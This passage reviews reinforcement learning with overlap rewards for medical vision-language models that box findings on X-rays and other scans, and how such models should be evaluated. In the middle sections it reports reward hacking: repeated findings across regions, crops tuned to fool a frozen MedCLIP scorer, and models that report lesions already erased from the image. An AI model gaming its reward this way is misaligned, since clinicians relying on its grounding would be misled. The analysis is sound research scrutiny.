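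Training on boxes also gave the best diagnostic accuracy on heel X-rays. But those boxes mark the heel bone rather than any disease, so they can't have taught the model what disease looks like. The model may have learned to focus on the right bone, or it may have benefited from practice in reasoning about heel X-rays. Repeating the experiment with the boxes shuffled between images would show how much of the gain depends on correct locations.

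### Correct regions with identical findings

In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra trained a model to list anatomical regions of a chest X-ray, with a name, box and description for each, before writing the report. When they rewarded only the boxes, the model located the regions correctly but wrote identical findings for different regions.

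This failure can easily arise under GRPO, because rewarding good boxes also reinforces whatever findings appear beside them. Musinguzi and colleagues call the behaviour reward hacking, though they don't report how often it happened. Repeating a finding doesn't raise the IoU, so it may be more accurate to say that the reward didn't penalise the descriptions for getting worse.

Their solution is the conditional factual reward described earlier. For one region, the total is:

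reward = IoU + RadGraph-F1 of the description, if IoU is above 0.25

reward = IoU, otherwise

A perfect description receives a total reward of 1.26 if its box has an IoU of 0.26, but only 0.24 if the IoU is 0.24. The check on location is loose, since a box that contains the whole region and has almost four times its area still passes.

The next table shows how well the final reports agreed with the radiologists' reports, measured by RadGraph-F1.

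| Rewards | RadGraph-F1 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 21.18 |
| Location only | 20.68 |
| Facts only | 20.27 |
| Both, with the threshold at 0.25 | 23.73 |

The paper's text calls the location-only version competitive with the full reward, but on this measure it scored 3 points lower and did not beat the version with neither reward. It did slightly better than that version on BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, which measure similarity of wording. The factual reward therefore seems to matter a good deal when the model is also rewarded for location.

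These results should be treated with caution because the runs used a quarter of the reinforcement learning data and the paper reports no spread over repeated runs. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. With both rewards and a threshold of 0.5, the score was 20.21, below the score with neither reward. With both rewards and a threshold of 0, all five reported measures are identical to those for the facts-only run, even though only the first run should have included a location reward. One set of figures may be a copying error, so the experiment can't show how much the threshold contributes.

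The boxes also mark anatomical regions rather than lesions. A box around the lower left lung is equally correct whether that lung is clear or full of fluid, so a high IoU doesn't show whether the model has recognized the finding. A reward for boxing lesions might improve the descriptions more, but this experiment didn't test that.

The figures behind ARIVE's reward ablation, from 142 images, also show a weak link between boxes and reports.

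| Rewards | Average IoU | F1 for findings in the report |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.474 | 0.505 |
| Without the box reward | 0.455 | 0.492 |
| Without the reward for findings in the report | 0.493 | 0.463 |

The box reward helped the reports only slightly, and Huang and colleagues conclude that localization alone is an insufficient proxy for report accuracy.

### Scoring what is inside the box

MedGround-R1 includes a reward for the content of the box. Xu and colleagues crop the image to the model's box and pass the crop and the phrase to MedCLIP, a model that represents medical images and text as lists of numbers. The reward is the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is higher when they point in more similar directions. MedCLIP doesn't change during training. Xu and colleagues argue that a box that misses the reference may still contain the right kind of abnormality, in which case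 it should get a higher reward than a box that contains nothing relevant.

In the ablation on MS-CXR described earlier, average IoU was 79.0 with all the rewards, 72.1 without MedCLIP's score and 2.7 without the overlap reward. Even a box around the whole image would probably have scored higher than 2.7, because many phrases in MS-CXR describe an enlarged heart, which fills far more than 3% of a chest X-ray. So MedCLIP's score was either too weak to guide the boxes or high for crops in the wrong places.

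MedCLIP's score fails alone but adds 7 points when combined with the overlap reward, probably because it can distinguish between boxes that all fail the overlap threshold. The table shows the advantages for four boxes with readable answers, first when only the last box passes the threshold and then when all four fail. The similarities are invented for illustration.

| MedCLIP similarity | Advantage if the last box passes | Advantage if every box fails |
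|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.46 | 1.53 |
| 0.25 | −0.58 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | −0.69 | −1.13 |
| 0.22 (last box) | 1.73 | −0.60 |

Small differences in similarity hardly matter if one box passes, but GRPO turns them into large advantages if none does. MedCLIP therefore has the most influence on the images that are hardest for the model. The 7-point gain may come mostly from providing any usable signal on those images, and a graded overlap reward might provide much of the same benefit. Xu and colleagues did not test one, so the ablation doesn't show that the model learned what the phrases mean from MedCLIP.

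A frozen scorer can also be wrong in predictable ways:

- **Lost context.** Radiologists judge the size of the heart against the width of the chest. A tight crop removes the rest of the chest, so an enlarged heart can look like a normal one. A crop may also be too small to show whether it comes from the left or right lung.
- **Associated objects.** Patients with air around the lung often have a chest drain. A crop of the drain might match the word "pneumothorax" better than a crop of the thin rim of air.
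- **The wrong lesion of the right kind.** If an image shows two nodules and the phrase describes one of them, a box around the other can still get a high similarity.

Because MedCLIP never changes, the model can learn to produce crops that MedCLIP overrates. DeepSeek avoided learned judges because of this kind of reward hacking. The overlap reward limits the problem in MedGround-R1, because a box that passes the overlap threshold will nearly always outscore one that fails.

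### Boxes based on where disease usually lies

A model can also get a high IoU by learning where a finding usually appears. For example, the heart is in roughly the same place on most frontal X-rays, so a model prompted to locate an enlarged heart can box it without checking whether it is enlarged. If the reference box is 450 pixels wide and 400 high, a box of the same size that is off by 50 pixels horizontally and 30 vertically has an IoU of 0.70, which is about the agreement Prakash and colleagues found between two radiologists for this finding.

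Phrases from reports make such guesses easier. "Small left effusion" gives the side, and fluid around the lung usually collects at the bottom when the patient is upright. The reward is the same whether the model saw the fluid or inferred its position from the phrase. When the image is unclear, boxing the most likely place is also the best way to earn reward. Radiologists also use knowledge of where disease usually appears, so relying on it is a defect only when the disease is somewhere unusual, or when the image shows no disease and the model draws the box anyway.

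*Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) compared models with a baseline that always draws a box in the centre of the image. Models without further training had average IoUs between 0.05 and 0.24, no better or only slightly better than the baseline. A harder baseline for a model trained on overlap would be a box at the usual position of each finding. If that box had an average IoU of 0.45, a trained model's score of 0.50 would be only a small improvement.

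The same paper found that a model's ability to draw boxes can change separately from its ability to answer questions. Fine-tuning on answers alone made a model stop producing boxes. A small amount of training on boxes then made it better at localization than any of the untrained models, while its answers stayed as accurate as before.

A correct diagnosis can likewise come from something other than the boxed region. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) points out that training data contain strong associations between diagnoses and patient details or the wording of questions. A model can learn these associations without finding the abnormality.

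A box can influence the diagnosis only if the model writes the box first, and even then the model still has access to the whole image and the question. Changing the box and checking whether the text changes tests this influence directly, as in the experiment with inserted boxes. *S-Chain* (2025) applies a similar test to a medical model called ExGra-Med, altering or removing the text that describes the region and examining the reasoning that follows.

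A developer could force the diagnosis to depend on the box by showing the model only the part of the image inside it. But *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* found that this lowered accuracy on closed-ended questions for every model tested, even when the box was perfect, probably because cropping removes context.

ARIVE keeps the full image and adds a close-up of each region as soon as it writes the box. Huang and colleagues compared this with text-only reasoning, before any reinforcement learning. On their 142 images, the close-ups raised the F1 for findings in the reasoning from 0.31 to 0.41, and for findings in the report from 0.37 to 0.41. On the much larger MIMIC-CXR test set, the F1 for findings in the report was 0.41 with or without close-ups. Adding close-ups therefore seems safer than cropping, but its benefit for the final report is uncertain.

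### Hiding the finding

If an answer depends on a finding, it should change when the finding disappears. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested this on 452 MS-CXR cases in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026). They asked whether a finding was present, used a black rectangle to cover the box a radiologist had drawn around it, and asked again. As a control, they covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that changed.

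| Model | Finding covered | Other area covered |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 |

At least two thirds of each model's correct answers stayed correct when the finding was covered. For Qwen3-VL-32B, covering the finding changed only slightly more answers than covering something else. Some findings had a second box that stayed visible, but the rates were similar when Lotfinia and colleagues looked only at findings with one box.

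The wording of the questions explains part of this. The finding was present in all of these cases, so "yes" was always correct, and a language model given no image scored 91.8%. But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the image. A classifier that uses only the image changed just 6.3% of its correct answers when the finding was covered, so it must often have relied on signs outside the box or on parts of the finding that the box left out.

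*When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) uses a more specific version of this test on photographs of the retina. Each question asks whether a named region contains hard exudates (fatty deposits), and the test compares covering that region with covering a random area of the same size. Because the question names the region, the correct answer depends on a known part of the image.

A black rectangle is easy to notice and may affect a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the disease. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) instead used software to replace the lesion with plausible tissue. For control images, they used the same software to alter a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. The test included colonoscopy, X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT images.

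Nine commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered correctly on 83% to 89% of images with a lesion. On the 219 images where the lesion was gone, they still reported it 41% to 62% of the time. None reported a finding on a plain grey image, so the question alone did not produce these answers. Something in the rest of the image, or in what remained of the lesion, must have contributed.

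Imperfect erasure accounts for some of the errors. Specialists examined 36 of the erased images and judged that 16 still showed the finding. On the 20 they judged free of it, the nine models still reported the finding 43% of the time on average (95% interval, 32% to 56%). The sample is small, but even 32% is a high error rate.

These two studies did not test the GRPO systems described earlier, so nobody yet knows how often MedGround-R1 or MedLoc-R1 would draw a box for a lesion that is no longer in the image. Their overlap rewards do little to discourage this, because every training image contains the target.

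### Rewarding answers that follow the evidence

Gurram and colleagues tried to correct the problem by training a 4-billion-parameter model, MedScope-4B, on original, erased and control-edited images, as well as images that never had a lesion. One stage sampled several answers and fine-tuned the model on those with the highest reward, which covered both whether a lesion was present and where it was. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one usually lost 2. A correct box earned another half point, but only on an image with a lesion.

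MedScope-4B reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions while answering correctly on 84.9% of the images with a lesion. The control edits show that it had not learned to answer "absent" whenever an image looked altered. On new data from other sources, it still reported only 8.3% of the erased lesions, but it answered correctly on just 47.6% of the images with a lesion, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

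The improvement also did not carry over to unedited images. Gurram and colleagues used 103 pairs of frames from colonoscopy videos. Each pair came from one patient and had one frame with a polyp and one without. The score was the share of polyp-free frames on which the model answered that there was no polyp, minus the share of polyp frames on which it gave that answer. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that always gave the same answer would score 0. MedScope-4B scored 0.24, the same as the model it started from.

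A later version, also trained on unedited images, scored 0.61 on pairs from a hospital that was not in its training data, but it reported 22.0% of the erased lesions in the new data as present, up from 8.3%. Erased images can teach a model to respond to the loss of a lesion, but the model apparently also needs real images with and without the finding.

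## How should a model trained on overlap be tested before anyone relies on it?

Developers who train a model on IoU usually test it on IoU too, using images held back from the same datasets. Yang and colleagues, for example, randomly split each of their three datasets into 80% for training and 20% for testing. The test images therefore come from the same sources as the training images, and their reference boxes reflect the same labelling habits.

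Testing on held-out images from the same dataset can detect memorization. For instance, it showed that a model's performance was getting worse after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on MS-CXR. But it can't detect faults that the training and test data share. If the annotators skipped small nodules, a model that ignores them isn't penalized. If they left wide margins, a model that copies those margins scores higher than one that draws tightly around the disease. If every image contains a lesion, the test can't show how the model handles a normal image.

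A random split can also make the model look better than it is. HAM10000 contains several photographs of some skin lesions, so splitting it by image rather than by lesion would put pictures of the same lesion in both the training and test sets.

Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Metrics Reloaded* that the medical question alone should determine the metric used to test image analysis software. The metric could then guide the training objective. Their recommendations come from a consortium of more than 70 experts. In their example, training on Dice overlap is no reason to test on Dice, and the same applies to IoU. Overlap and boundary measures make sense for radiotherapy planning, which needs exact contours, but a tool that points a radiologist to a possible nodule needs a different metric.

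Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025) write in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* that most new AI methods never reach clinical practice, largely because their validation is weak.

### When has a box found the lesion?

Counting found and missed lesions requires a rule for what counts as a hit, which Maier-Hein and colleagues call the localization criterion. They recommend box IoU when the user needs a rough outline. When only the position matters, they suggest using the distance between centres or checking whether a point falls inside the reference. They also advise a lower IoU threshold when structures are small or vary a lot in size.

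The choice of criterion can change the result completely. Yang and colleagues give coordinates for two images, the heel from the first section and a thyroid nodule, each with one box from the fixed-threshold model and one from the rising-threshold model. The table applies five criteria to these boxes.

| Box | IoU | IoU at least 0.1 | IoU at least 0.3 | IoU at least 0.5 | Box's centre inside reference | Reference's centre inside box |
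|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heel, fixed | 0.23 | hit | miss | miss | miss | hit |
| Heel, rising | 0.84 | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit |
| Nodule, fixed | 0.31 | hit | hit | miss | hit | miss |
| Nodule, rising | 0.53 | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit |

At a threshold of 0.1 the two models tie, but at 0.5 the rising-threshold model has two hits and the other has none. Both results are valid, because a radiologist would probably find the nodule with either model's box, but only the rising-threshold model's box gives a fair idea of the nodule's extent.

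An overlap threshold as low as 0.1 has precedents in medical imaging. *Understanding differences in applying DETR to natural and medical images* (2024), a paper on a family of object detectors, uses it and cites earlier medical work that did the same. A strict threshold is also hard to defend for findings on which two radiologists' boxes often overlap by less than 0.5.

Loose criteria can also accept poor boxes. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) points out that a very large box easily passes a test that only checks whether it contains the reference's centre. The oversized heel box in the table passes this way.

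Box IoU can also fail when disease lies in separate pieces. Suppose a reference box 100 pixels wide encloses two patches, each 20 pixels wide, with a 60-pixel gap between them. A predicted box of the same height that covers only the gap would have an IoU of 0.60 but contain no disease.

### Found lesions against false alarms

A clinic would want to know what share of lesions the model finds and how many false boxes a reader has to dismiss. The free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve plots the first against the second. Drawing it requires a confidence score for every box. The tester sets a cutoff, discards the boxes that score below it, counts hits and false alarms among the rest, and repeats this with other cutoffs.

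Take an invented test with 100 X-rays, of which 40 contain a total of 50 lesions and 60 are normal.

| Confidence cutoff | Lesions found | False boxes | Sensitivity | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 5 | 40% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 50 | 76% | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 42 | 100 | 84% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 400 | 90% | 4.00 |

The last step finds three more lesions but also produces 300 more false boxes, which an average IoU over the labelled lesions would not reflect.

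Some studies summarize the curve with a FROC score, the mean sensitivity at a few chosen rates of false boxes per image. With rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the score would be 73%. Maier-Hein and colleagues find the score easier to interpret clinically than average precision but warn that studies choose different rates.

Normal images also affect average precision and FROC curves differently. Suppose the tester doubles the size of the test set by adding normal X-rays, and the model draws no boxes on them. Average precision stays the same if it is calculated from all the boxes pooled together, because the hits and false alarms haven't changed. The number of false boxes per image halves, which improves the FROC curve. Two FROC curves can therefore be compared only if their test sets have a similar mix of normal and abnormal images.

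The number of false boxes doesn't show how many normal images are affected. Fifty false boxes might sit on ten normal images or on fifty. Specificity can't be calculated for boxes because, as *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) notes, object detection has no true negatives. There is no way to count the places where a model rightly drew nothing. But a tester can report the share of normal images on which the model drew at least one box.

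The share of normal images on which a model draws a box matters a great deal when disease is rare. Suppose a model draws a box on 90% of abnormal images and 20% of normal ones. If half of the test images are abnormal, 82% of the images with a box show disease. In a screening clinic where 5% of images are abnormal, only 19% of the images with a box show disease.

If a tester averages F1 over images instead, normal images need a special rule, because F1 is zero divided by zero when the model correctly draws no boxes. Maier-Hein and colleagues would score that case as 1. A model that never draws a box then scores 1 on every normal image, so sensitivity has to be reported alongside the average.

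Some apparent false alarms will be real findings that the annotators left out. A radiologist could estimate roughly how many by reviewing a sample of the apparent false alarms.

### Small lesions disappear in an average

Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each size range when structures vary a lot in size. An overall average can hide poor results on lesions. Liu and colleagues' model, RadSight, had an average IoU of about 64 out of 100 on CT scans across organs and lesions, but for lesions alone it scored 8.3 in the pancreas, 7.6 in the kidney and 2.6 in the liver. They attribute the low lesion scores to scarce training examples and to patients with several small, scattered lesions, and they say that RadSight locates larger lesions accurately.

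Part of the drop comes from measuring overlap in three dimensions. A box that is 10% too wide on every side has an IoU of 0.69 in a flat image and 0.58 in a volume. This difference is far too small to explain a score of 2.6.

The average IoU that Liu and colleagues use can be high even when a model misses lesions and draws false boxes. They pair predicted and reference boxes one to one, starting with the highest overlap, and accept a pair if its IoU is at least 0.3. When an image has several boxes, only the accepted pairs enter the average. Suppose a scan has three lesions and the model draws five boxes, one of which matches a lesion with an IoU of 0.70. The scan contributes 0.70 to the average, although the model missed two lesions and drew four false boxes.

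Precision and recall, which Liu and colleagues calculate from the same matches, show the problem. In this example, precision is only 20% and recall is 33%.

Splitting results by abnormality size leaves fewer cases in each group, so the margins of error grow. If a model finds 12 of 20 small nodules, its sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 81%. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for every metric when the test set is small.

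### Images from other hospitals

A new hospital has different scanners, patients and annotators. MedScope-4B, the model that Gurram and colleagues trained on erased lesions, recognized far fewer lesions in data from other sources than in its own test data. Testing on a random split of the original data could not have revealed this drop.

Liu and colleagues tested RadSight on BTCV, a collection of abdominal CT scans, without training on it. RadSight reached an F1 of 80.7 out of 100, compared with 29.2 for an earlier CT model called M3D. The average IoU was only 47.5, so RadSight often found the right place without fitting its boxes closely. These results are encouraging, but they are little evidence of how well RadSight would locate lesions, because the targets were organs, which every patient has in roughly the same position.

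A fall in IoU at a new hospital can mean that the model is missing lesions or that the annotators there draw their boxes differently. Reporting a strict and a loose criterion together helps to separate these causes. If fewer predicted boxes reach an IoU of 0.5 but just as many have their centre inside the reference box, the model probably still finds the lesions and the drawing convention has changed. If both figures fall, the model is missing lesions.

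### Boxes without confidence scores

Most vision-language models write boxes as text with no confidence scores, so a tester can't vary a cutoff to draw a FROC curve. Testing gives a single point, the model's sensitivity at one rate of false alarms.

Single points can be hard to compare. Suppose two models take the invented test with 50 lesions in 100 images. Model A finds 35 lesions and draws 30 false boxes, while model B finds 45 and draws 60. With only these results, the tester has to decide how much a missed lesion matters relative to a false alarm. A full curve for each model would let the tester compare them at the same rate of false alarms.

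For this situation, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend a measure based on counts, such as the F-beta score:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × hits / [(1 + β²) × hits + β² × missed lesions + false boxes]

A β above 1 gives more weight to missed lesions.

| Model | F-beta with β = 1 | F-beta with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The ranking reverses. Model B finds ten more lesions but also draws 30 more false boxes, so it is the better choice for anyone who would accept more than three false boxes for each extra lesion it finds.

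Yang and colleagues use a different substitute. They calculate the share of boxes that reach each IoU threshold from 0.50 to 0.95, in steps of 0.05, and average the ten results. They call the average "mAP", but it doesn't use precision or confidence. The 3-billion-parameter models scored as follows.

| Training | Skin | Heel | Thyroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.1 | 56.3 | 36.1 |
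| GRPO, fixed threshold of 0.5 | 31.9 | 21.4 | 20.8 |
| GRPO, raw IoU | 66.7 | 35.3 | 29.3 |
| MedLoc-R1 | 73.9 | 59.0 | 38.0 |

Averaging scores over overlap thresholds from 0.5 upward gives tighter boxes a higher score, which a single threshold of 0.5 doesn't. But the average varies the overlap required, whereas a FROC curve varies how readily the model reports a finding. The average is in effect a rescaled IoU, with anything below 0.5 counted as zero.

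Averaging the score over ten IoU thresholds can also favour the less useful model. Suppose one model boxes every lesion with an IoU of 0.62, and another boxes half of them with an IoU of 0.96 and misses the rest. The first model scores 30 because its boxes pass only three of the ten thresholds. The second scores 50 because its boxes pass all ten, but for only half the lesions.

A tester can sometimes recover a confidence score. For questions about whether a finding is present, Liu and colleagues use the probability the model gives to "yes". With this score, the 4-billion-parameter RadSight ranked an image with the disease above one without it 81% of the time, averaged over 82 diseases. But the score applies to the whole image, so it doesn't help choose between two boxes.

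Another option is to sample several answers and score each box by the fraction of answers that contain a similar box. A box that appears in six of eight answers would score 0.75. These scores could be used to plot a FROC curve, but sampling eight answers takes eight times as much computation as sampling one. The method may also work badly after reinforcement learning, which can make a model's sampled answers more alike and leave most boxes with scores near 0 or 1.

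### Several boxes on one lesion

General-purpose models often scatter several small boxes over one lesion. Fecso and colleagues argue that one-to-one matching penalizes these models unfairly, because it can count such a lesion as missed and every box as a false alarm. They designed Aggregated IoU for their benchmark of retinal scans.

1. For each reference box, the program collects every predicted box whose overlap with it exceeds 10% of the smaller box's area.
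2. It merges the collected boxes into one shape and calculates the IoU between that shape and the reference box.
3. The lesion counts as found if this IoU is at least 0.3.
4. A predicted box counts as a false alarm only if no reference box collected it.

The table compares this with one-to-one matching at the same threshold of 0.3.

| Model's answer | One-to-one matching | Aggregated IoU |
|---|---|---|
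| Four boxes, each on a different quarter of one lesion | 0 of 1 found, 4 false alarms | 1 of 1 found, 0 false alarms |
| Five identical, exact boxes on one lesion | 1 of 1 found, 4 false alarms | 1 of 1 found, 0 false alarms |
| One box over two 60-pixel patches with a 40-pixel gap | 1 of 2 found, 0 false alarms | 2 of 2 found, 0 false alarms |
| One box around the whole image, with one small lesion | 0 of 1 found, 1 false alarm | 0 of 1 found, 0 false alarms |

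The first and third results seem fairer than under one-to-one matching. The single box over two patches received a soft-F1 reward of only 0.25 earlier. The last result is too lenient. Once a box's overlap with a lesion's reference box exceeds a tenth of the smaller box's area, it can't count as a false alarm, however badly it fits. Duplicates aren't penalized either. This leniency does little harm when testing models that weren't trained on Aggregated IoU, but as a reward, Aggregated IoU would have the weakness that Lu and colleagues criticized in an earlier reward for documents.

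Fecso and colleagues also asked each model whether each kind of abnormality was present. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on scans with the abnormality and its accuracy on scans without it. The table shows the leading general-purpose model on each measure and their own fine-tuned model.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy on presence |
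|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-30B | 23.7 | 47.9 | 16.5 | 67.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 18.5 | 55.0 | 12.4 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.0 | 22.8 | 9.9 | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.9 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 71.4 |

Diagnosis and location need separate tests, because a model can do well at one and poorly at the other. Among the general-purpose models, the best at recognizing abnormalities is poor at locating them, and only InternVL leads on more than one measure (F1 and recall). The fine-tuned model's results also vary by type of abnormality. For drusen (small deposits under the retina), its balanced accuracy on presence was 82.7, but its F1 for boxes was only 28.7. For fibrosis, its balanced accuracy was close to chance, at 50.9, while its F1 for boxes was 47.5.

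A model can also score much higher on finding abnormalities than on overlap. On macular holes, the fine-tuned model had an F1 of 95.1 and an average Aggregated IoU of 55.0, so it nearly always found the hole but often drew a box of the wrong size.

The models' ranking on F1 was more robust. It hardly changed when Fecso and colleagues used the second human reading as the reference (a rank correlation of 0.96) or when they varied the overlap threshold over a wide range. Neither check replaced the matching method, so they don't show which models gain most from merging their fragments.

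### Do the boxes help clinicians?

Fecso and colleagues consider missed lesions especially serious, because a reader can dismiss a false box at a glance, while nothing in the model's output points to a lesion it missed. This is plausible, but only a study with readers can test the assumption that they dismiss false boxes and keep searching outside the correct ones.

In a 2022 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Lee and colleagues tested a commercial system that marks consolidation and pneumothorax on chest X-rays. On average, clinicians made better diagnoses with its help, but the benefit varied considerably with their background. The system's measured accuracy also depended heavily on how closely its marks had to match the true location. Because the study compared readings with and without the whole system, it doesn't show how much the marks contributed.

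In a small test by Myronenko and colleagues, a bare list of findings saved radiologists almost no time, which is a hint that location could matter. A correct box would shorten the search for each finding, but a wrong one might lengthen it or lead the radiologist to stop looking too early.

No published reader study appears to have tested whether boxes from a model trained with an overlap reward help or mislead clinicians. The closest evaluation is that of ARIVE, in which a radiologist graded the written reports but not the usefulness of the boxes. Fecso and colleagues, who trained their model without such a reward, name prospective reader studies as a next step.

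A useful study would have the same clinicians read images without boxes, with the model's boxes and, for some images, with deliberately wrong boxes. It would record diagnoses, reading time and lesions missed outside the boxes. It could also show some readers boxes with an IoU of about 0.5 and others boxes at 0.8 for the same lesions. If both groups read equally well, the extra overlap would have no value for that task.
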